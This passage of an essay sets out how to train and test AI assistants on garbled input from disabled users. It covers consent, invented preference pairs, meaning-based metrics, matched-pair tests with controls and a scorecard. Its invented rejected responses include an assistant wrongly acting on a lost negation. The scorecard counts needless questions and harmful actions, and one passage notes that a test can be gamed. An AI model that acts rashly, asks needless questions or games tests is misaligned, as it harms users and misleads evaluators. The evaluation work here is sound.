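### Consent and privacy

The most useful training data would pair the text an assistant received with the message the person intended. Such data are sensitive because a request about a carer, a medicine or a bank payment can reveal a lot about someone, and an unusual way of writing may identify them even after their name is removed. Condado and Lobo point out that speech recordings can reveal a health condition, and they kept all recordings and processing on Condado's own devices.

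For CollabLLM's trial, the researchers asked workers to agree to the public release of their text, told them to leave out personal information, and scanned the text for it. These steps are sensible for invented writing tasks but not enough for everyday messages, which often mention other people who have not given consent. People should be able to contribute one message without sharing their whole history, and the assistant should work just as well for those who refuse.

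The consent process also has to be accessible. A switch user should be able to agree, refuse or withdraw in a few selections, and a screen reader user should hear exactly which text they would share. Withdrawal is simplest with personal adaptation, because deleting the person's add-on and stored data removes what the system learned from them. Removing one person's influence from a large shared model is much harder.

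Workers in the CollabLLM trial earned $10 for a conversation of at least eight turns, which took 28 minutes on average, so they made more than $20 an hour. A switch user who wrote ten words per turn at 1.7 words a minute would need 47 minutes just to type eight turns, and would earn less than $13 an hour. Paying by the hour would be fairer, and would avoid rewarding people for writing less than they normally do.

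### Three training examples

These invented examples show how a developer might pair each message with a preferred and a rejected response.

| | Dictation | Screen reader and keyboard | Single switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | The user said earlier that their car is at the garage until Monday | The user has attached a lease with one section on tenants' rights | The calendar shows a hospital appointment at 10 am on Friday |
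| **Text received** | text Marcus that I can lend him the car this weekend | Sumarise the tenants rites section | taxi 9 fri hosp |
| **Preferred response** | Before I text Marcus, is the car available or still at the garage? | "Tenants' rights" says that… (followed by a full summary) | 1. Book a taxi from home to the hospital, Friday 9 am. 2. Change the details. 3. Cancel. |
| **Rejected response** | I've told Marcus he can borrow the car this weekend! | I can't find a section about rites. Could you check your spelling? | Happy to help! Where should the taxi collect you, and at what time? |

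In the dictation example, the earlier message makes a lost "can't" likely, and a text to Marcus can't be unsent. The two possible answers, "available" and "at the garage", also sound very different. The training data should include the same request from someone whose car is not at the garage, for which the preferred response would keep "can" and show the draft for approval.

"Rites" and "rights" sound the same through a screen reader, and only one section of the lease fits. Asking which section the user meant would waste their time, and commenting on their spelling would not help. The preferred response names the section first, so the user can quickly tell if the assistant chose the wrong one. It also gives the full summary, because a spelling mistake is no reason to simplify the content.

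The calendar makes 9 am much more likely than 9 pm for the taxi. Booking costs money, so the assistant should still ask for confirmation, which the switch user can give by selecting a number and sending it. The rejected response is an open question, and a six-word answer to it would take this user about three and a half minutes. For a fast typist, the open question would be only slightly worse, so the example should record the time and effort of replying as well as which response the person preferred.

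## How to test whether an assistant understands these users

A developer who trains an assistant on examples like these still has to test whether it understands people better. Word error rate can't show this, because it counts a harmless wrong word the same as a harmful one. It also measures only the transcript, while the person cares about what the assistant does next.

### Measures of meaning

Researchers have several alternatives, and each can miss something important.

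| Measure | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Whether two texts have similar meanings overall | A lost "not" |
| Entailment | Whether each text logically follows from the other | How badly a mistake would affect the person |
| SemScore | A mix of entailment, embedding similarity and sound | A reversed meaning in a sentence that otherwise matches |
| Intent accuracy | Whether software identifies the right type of request | A wrong name, date or amount |
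| Slot accuracy | Whether it extracts the right details | Anything that isn't a listed detail, such as tone |
| Task completion | Whether the right thing happened in the end | How much work the person had to do |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, but so can texts that contradict each other. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) compares "The project deadline is flexible" with "The project deadline is not flexible". BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, gave the pair a high score of 0.87.

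Entailment measures are better at catching this. In Zheng and colleagues' Judge-Editor study, damaged transcripts averaged 88 out of 100 on whole-sentence embedding similarity before repair, but only 56 on entailment. The best repairs raised the embedding score by less than 2 points and the entailment score by more than 7. But entailment software is trained mostly on full sentences, so it may be unreliable on terse input like "physio tue to thu not am".

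SemScore, which the Speech Accessibility Project's competition used alongside word error rate, combines three scores:

SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × similarity of sound

Phukon and colleagues chose the weights to match the ratings of six people, who judged how well 100 transcripts of dysarthric speech preserved the meaning. The combined score had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings, higher than any of its parts. (*SeMaScore*, despite its name, is a different measure.)

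One pair of transcripts from the competition shows the advantage of SemScore over word error rate. The speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with a word error rate of 20% and a SemScore of 42. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which most people would rather send, with a word error rate of 40% and a SemScore of 90.

In SemScore, a good score on one part can make up for a bad score on another, so a transcript with zero entailment can still score nearly 60 if it matches in every other way. I would therefore report entailment separately for any message where a lost negation could do harm.

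Word error rate is still useful for ranking recognisers. Across 29 competition systems, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between word error rate and SemScore, so systems with fewer wrong words nearly always preserved more meaning. Word error rate is much less reliable for comparing individual transcripts. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) asked 119 people to choose the better of two transcripts. When everyone who judged a pair agreed, the transcript they chose also had the lower word error rate 75% of the time. Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words raised this agreement to 86%, and the best embedding measure was only slightly better. The recordings were of people reading audiobooks, and the participants judged fluency as well as meaning, so the result may not hold for a dysarthric speaker's requests.

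The most direct test of an assistant that takes actions is whether it completes the task. In the voice-assistant test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-Realtime scored 88% for choosing the right tools and 68% for filling in the details, but completed only 60% of the requests. The tools were simulated and always returned the same results, so a wrong booking could do no harm and software could check each action.

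### Building a matched-pair test

A good test separates the effect of the input channel from the assistant's general ability. It can do this by giving the assistant the same request in clean and altered forms:

1. Write down what the person wants, what the assistant can know from the context, and which results would be acceptable.
2. Write a clean version of the request, then collect or simulate the message that would arrive through each technology.
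3. Give the assistant each version in a new conversation with the same context, and repeat this several times because its answers vary.
4. Compare each response with both the intended result and the response to the clean version.
5. Add a control, which is a similar message that really does mean something else.

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average effect of the input channel over N requests is:

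Change = (1/N) × Σ (result for altered version − result for clean version)

This average can hide many changed results. If an alteration breaks 20 requests out of 200 and happens to fix 18 others, the success rate falls by only one percentage point, although 38 requests got a different result. Tran (2026), describing *perturber*, a tool for altering test questions, reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Testers should therefore report how many requests broke and how many improved. They should also run the clean version twice, because some answers change by chance, as they did in HIVE.

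The controls stop an assistant from getting a good score by ignoring differences. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large set of tests, separately measured whether answers stayed the same after harmless changes and whether they changed when the meaning did. It used ready-made examples for the second test because changes in meaning are hard to generate automatically. Hu and colleagues included a simple control in HIVE by reordering multiple-choice options, which changes the letter of the right answer.

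I think evaluators should score each altered message together with its control, and give credit only if the assistant gets both right. An assistant that always assumes "can" should be "can't" will be right about every lost negation and wrong about every control, so it scores 50% if each message counts separately and 0% if they count as pairs.

If both messages in a pair have the same words and context, the assistant should ask what the user meant or give an answer that works for both.

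Testers also need to check that alterations meant to preserve a text's meaning actually do. Tran had a language model judge this. It judged that the meaning was preserved in 67% of the alterations that were supposed to preserve it and 15% of those that weren't. Some of the low scores didn't reflect real faults, such as when the model counted an added introduction as a change to the message. But the check also exposed two faults in the tool. When the alterations imitate assistive technology input, people who use that technology should do at least some of the checking, since a language model may not know what a switch user's shorthand usually means.

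### A scorecard

No single number covers everything that earlier sections have identified as important. A test could report seven:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Intention recovered | Requests where the final result is what the person meant |
| Needless questions | Questions that the message and its context had already answered |
| Missed questions | Times the assistant went ahead although the meaning was unclear and a mistake mattered |
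| Over-correction | Controls where it changed something the person meant |
| Tone and quality | Differences from its response to the clean version, such as a missing warning or simpler language |
| Harmful actions | Wrong payments, messages or deletions, and dangerous advice, with the severity of each |
| Time or selections to success | All the person's work from the first letter to the right result, including corrections |

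Test results should show needless and missed questions together, because an assistant can easily reduce one by increasing the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does something similar for refusals, plotting how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are with legitimate ones.

Before they see any results, testers should decide which of the assistant's questions count as needless, and they should decide this separately for typists and switch users. A confirmation before a payment shouldn't count as needless for anyone.

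Raters can judge tone and quality by comparing the responses to the clean and altered versions of a message without knowing which response goes with which version. Raters who see the untidy message may think a simplified answer suits it.

If testers average time to success over only the successful attempts, an assistant can appear faster because its slowest users quit. Testers should report the share of users who never succeeded alongside the time for those who did.

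### Three constructed requests

The invented requests below each have a control with a different right answer.

| | Dictation | Screen reader and keyboard | Single switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intention** | Order 15 stamps | Add flour to my shopping list | I've had an itchy rash for three days. Should I see a doctor? |
| **Text received** | order 50 stamps | add flower to my shopping list | rash 3 days itchy see dr |
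| **Context** | The user is posting 15 invitations | The list has eggs, butter and sugar | None |
| **Control** | The same text, but with 50 invitations to post | add flowers to my shopping list | rash 3 days itchy lips swollen see dr |
| **Right response to the control** | Confirm, then order 50 | Add flowers | Advise urgent medical help |

Suppose an assistant handles the control correctly but responds to the dictated request with "Order 50 stamps?" The user hears "fifteen", says yes, and gets 35 stamps too many. A better question would have been "Shall I order one stamp for each invitation?"

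The assistant also adds flour to the second user's list, which is right, but it does the same for the control user, who wanted flowers.

The assistant answers the clean version of the third request with immediate advice and a list of symptoms that need urgent care. It answers the switch user's version by first asking, "Could you tell me more about your symptoms?" The user writes an eight-word reply and gets suitable advice, but without the list of urgent symptoms. The assistant correctly treats the control as urgent.

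| Measure | Stamps | Flour | Rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention recovered | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needless questions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed questions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-correction on the control | No | Yes | No |
| Tone and quality | Same | Same | List of urgent symptoms missing |
| Harmful actions | 35 unwanted stamps | None | None |
| Writing time to success | Never succeeded | 9 seconds | 7.8 minutes |

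The times are based on assumed writing speeds of 40 words a minute for the keyboard user and 1.7 for the switch user. Without the needless question, the switch user would have finished writing in 2.9 minutes.

On a test that used only the three altered messages, the assistant would get credit for recovering the intention in two of them. When the messages are scored in pairs, the assistant succeeds only on the pair about the rash. Even for that pair, a measure of task completion would not capture the extra five minutes or the missing list.

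### Where the test messages come from

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated errors | Cheap, and the intention is certain | The errors may not be realistic |
| Recordings replayed through a recogniser | Real speech, and easy to repeat with new software | Many recordings are of set sentences, not requests |
| Logs shared with consent | Real requests in their real context | The intention is often unknown |
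| Live sessions with disabled participants | Shows the person's effort and reactions | Slow, expensive and tiring |

Simulation is a reasonable way to start, particularly for switch errors that follow a known letter grid. It works less well for speech. Hu and colleagues built a version of HIVE in which a synthetic voice read each question to a recogniser, but they left that version out of their results because synthetic speech is so clear that the transcript is almost the same as the original text. They concluded that a proper test needs recordings of people.

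Recordings of disabled speakers are personal, so the Speech Accessibility Project kept its competition's test recordings on a private server and ran the teams' systems there. This also makes it harder for a developer to train a system on the test recordings. Testers would find it difficult to do the same with a commercial assistant that runs only on its developer's computers, because they would have to send it the test messages.

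Logs contain the errors and shorthand that people really send. A later correction such as "sight not site" can reveal what someone meant, but errors that nobody noticed will look like correct messages. Logs also leave out people who gave up. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult real conversations, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Error rates from a test made only from failed dictation wouldn't represent average use either.

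Only live sessions can measure everything on the scorecard. Lin and colleagues gave their speakers a situation and let them word the request themselves. This works well here too, because the testers know the intention without a switch user having to write it out a second time. Participants should also help decide what counts as a good result. According to *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), relatively few studies of stuttered speech report involving people who stutter or speech therapists in evaluating systems or interpreting the systems' errors.

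### Can a language model stand in for a disabled user?

Testing questions and corrections requires someone to answer the assistant. Developers may want to use a language model, which can simulate thousands of users overnight. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes the general case for simulating people this way, but acknowledges that only rigorous testing against real behaviour can show whether it works. The paper also cites a review that concluded such proposals conflict with the basic values of research with human participants.

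There are particular reasons for doubt when the simulated person is disabled:

- Earlier research cited in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) found that model-written personas can seem informative and consistent but often rely on stereotypes and lack the nuance of personas that people write.
- *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* cites a three-month study in which AI systems misrepresented how disabled people use assistive technology.
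- *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites evidence that models find it hard to simulate people with different backgrounds, especially without examples.

A simulated switch user might therefore answer six questions when a real one would give up after two. The CollabLLM trial described earlier found a similar gap between simulated and real users, though not disabled ones.

*NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool that helps designers consider cognitive diversity, suggests a more modest use of simulation. Its language model produces explicit assumptions that designers can edit, rather than speaking as a neurodivergent person, and the tool shows how those assumptions affect a fixed task. A simulated switch user could work the same way, with a hidden intention, a delay of seven seconds per selection and a set chance of pressing late. Tests with it could show that a new version of an assistant asks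 twice as many open questions as the last one, but not whether people find the assistant patronising or how many questions they will put up with.

### Why averages hide the people who do worst

Phukon and colleagues compared two recognisers on dysarthric speech. One had trained on such speech, and the other was a small version of Whisper without extra training. Their overall word error rates were almost the same, but the results by severity were very different:

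| Severity | Trained on dysarthric speech | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| High | 51.5% | 68.4% |
| Medium | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| Low | 21.3% | 19.6% |
| Very low | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| All speakers | 23.3% | 24.6% |

The choice makes a difference of 17 percentage points for people with the most severe dysarthria. The average in the last row barely reflects this because they contributed only about 2 of the 21 hours of audio.

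An assistant's results could hide the same problem, so testers should report them separately for each technology and level of difficulty. For written messages, a diagnosis is a poor measure of difficulty. Selections per minute would be more useful for switch users, and the recogniser's usual error rate would be more useful for people who dictate. People at the same level can differ a lot, so testers should also report the spread between individuals and the results for the worst-served tenth of users.

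Reporting by group only works if each group is large enough. Zheng and colleagues could analyse the competition results separately for Parkinson's disease and ALS, but the final test had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to do the same for them. Detecting rare harms requires even larger samples. If an assistant takes no harmful actions in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

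Relative scores can also mislead. In *VocalBench-DF*, Liu and colleagues gave a small model, Mini-Omni, a relative score of 0.96 with background music, but it answered only 11% of the questions correctly without the music. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-Realtime completed 96% of the finance requests but only 31% of the housing ones.

### What existing tests cover

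There seems to be no benchmark from 2026 that tests assistants on messages disabled people have written with dictation, a screen reader or a switch. The closest ones each cover part of the problem:

| Test | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *VocalBench-DF* (2025) | Repetitions, pauses and corrections, with Parkinson's disease and stroke as part of the motivation | Real disabled speakers, since a synthetic voice produced the speech |
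| *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) | Real hesitant speech and completed actions | Any reported recruitment of people with speech disabilities |
| HIVE (2026) | Matched pairs for dictation and typing errors | Real speech, switch errors and conversation |
| *AccessEval* (2025) | The quality of answers to questions that mention a disability | Errors from assistive technology |

Developers' own reports don't clearly cover these users either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on bias, healthcare, computer use and performance in different languages, but no section heading refers to assistive technology or dictated, misspelled or abbreviated input.

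A developer could start by adapting tests it already runs. Anthropic's card, for example, includes results for HealthBench, a healthcare test. Anthropic could rewrite some HealthBench questions as dictated text with recognition errors, or as a switch user's shorthand, and check whether Claude gives the same medical advice to both versions.
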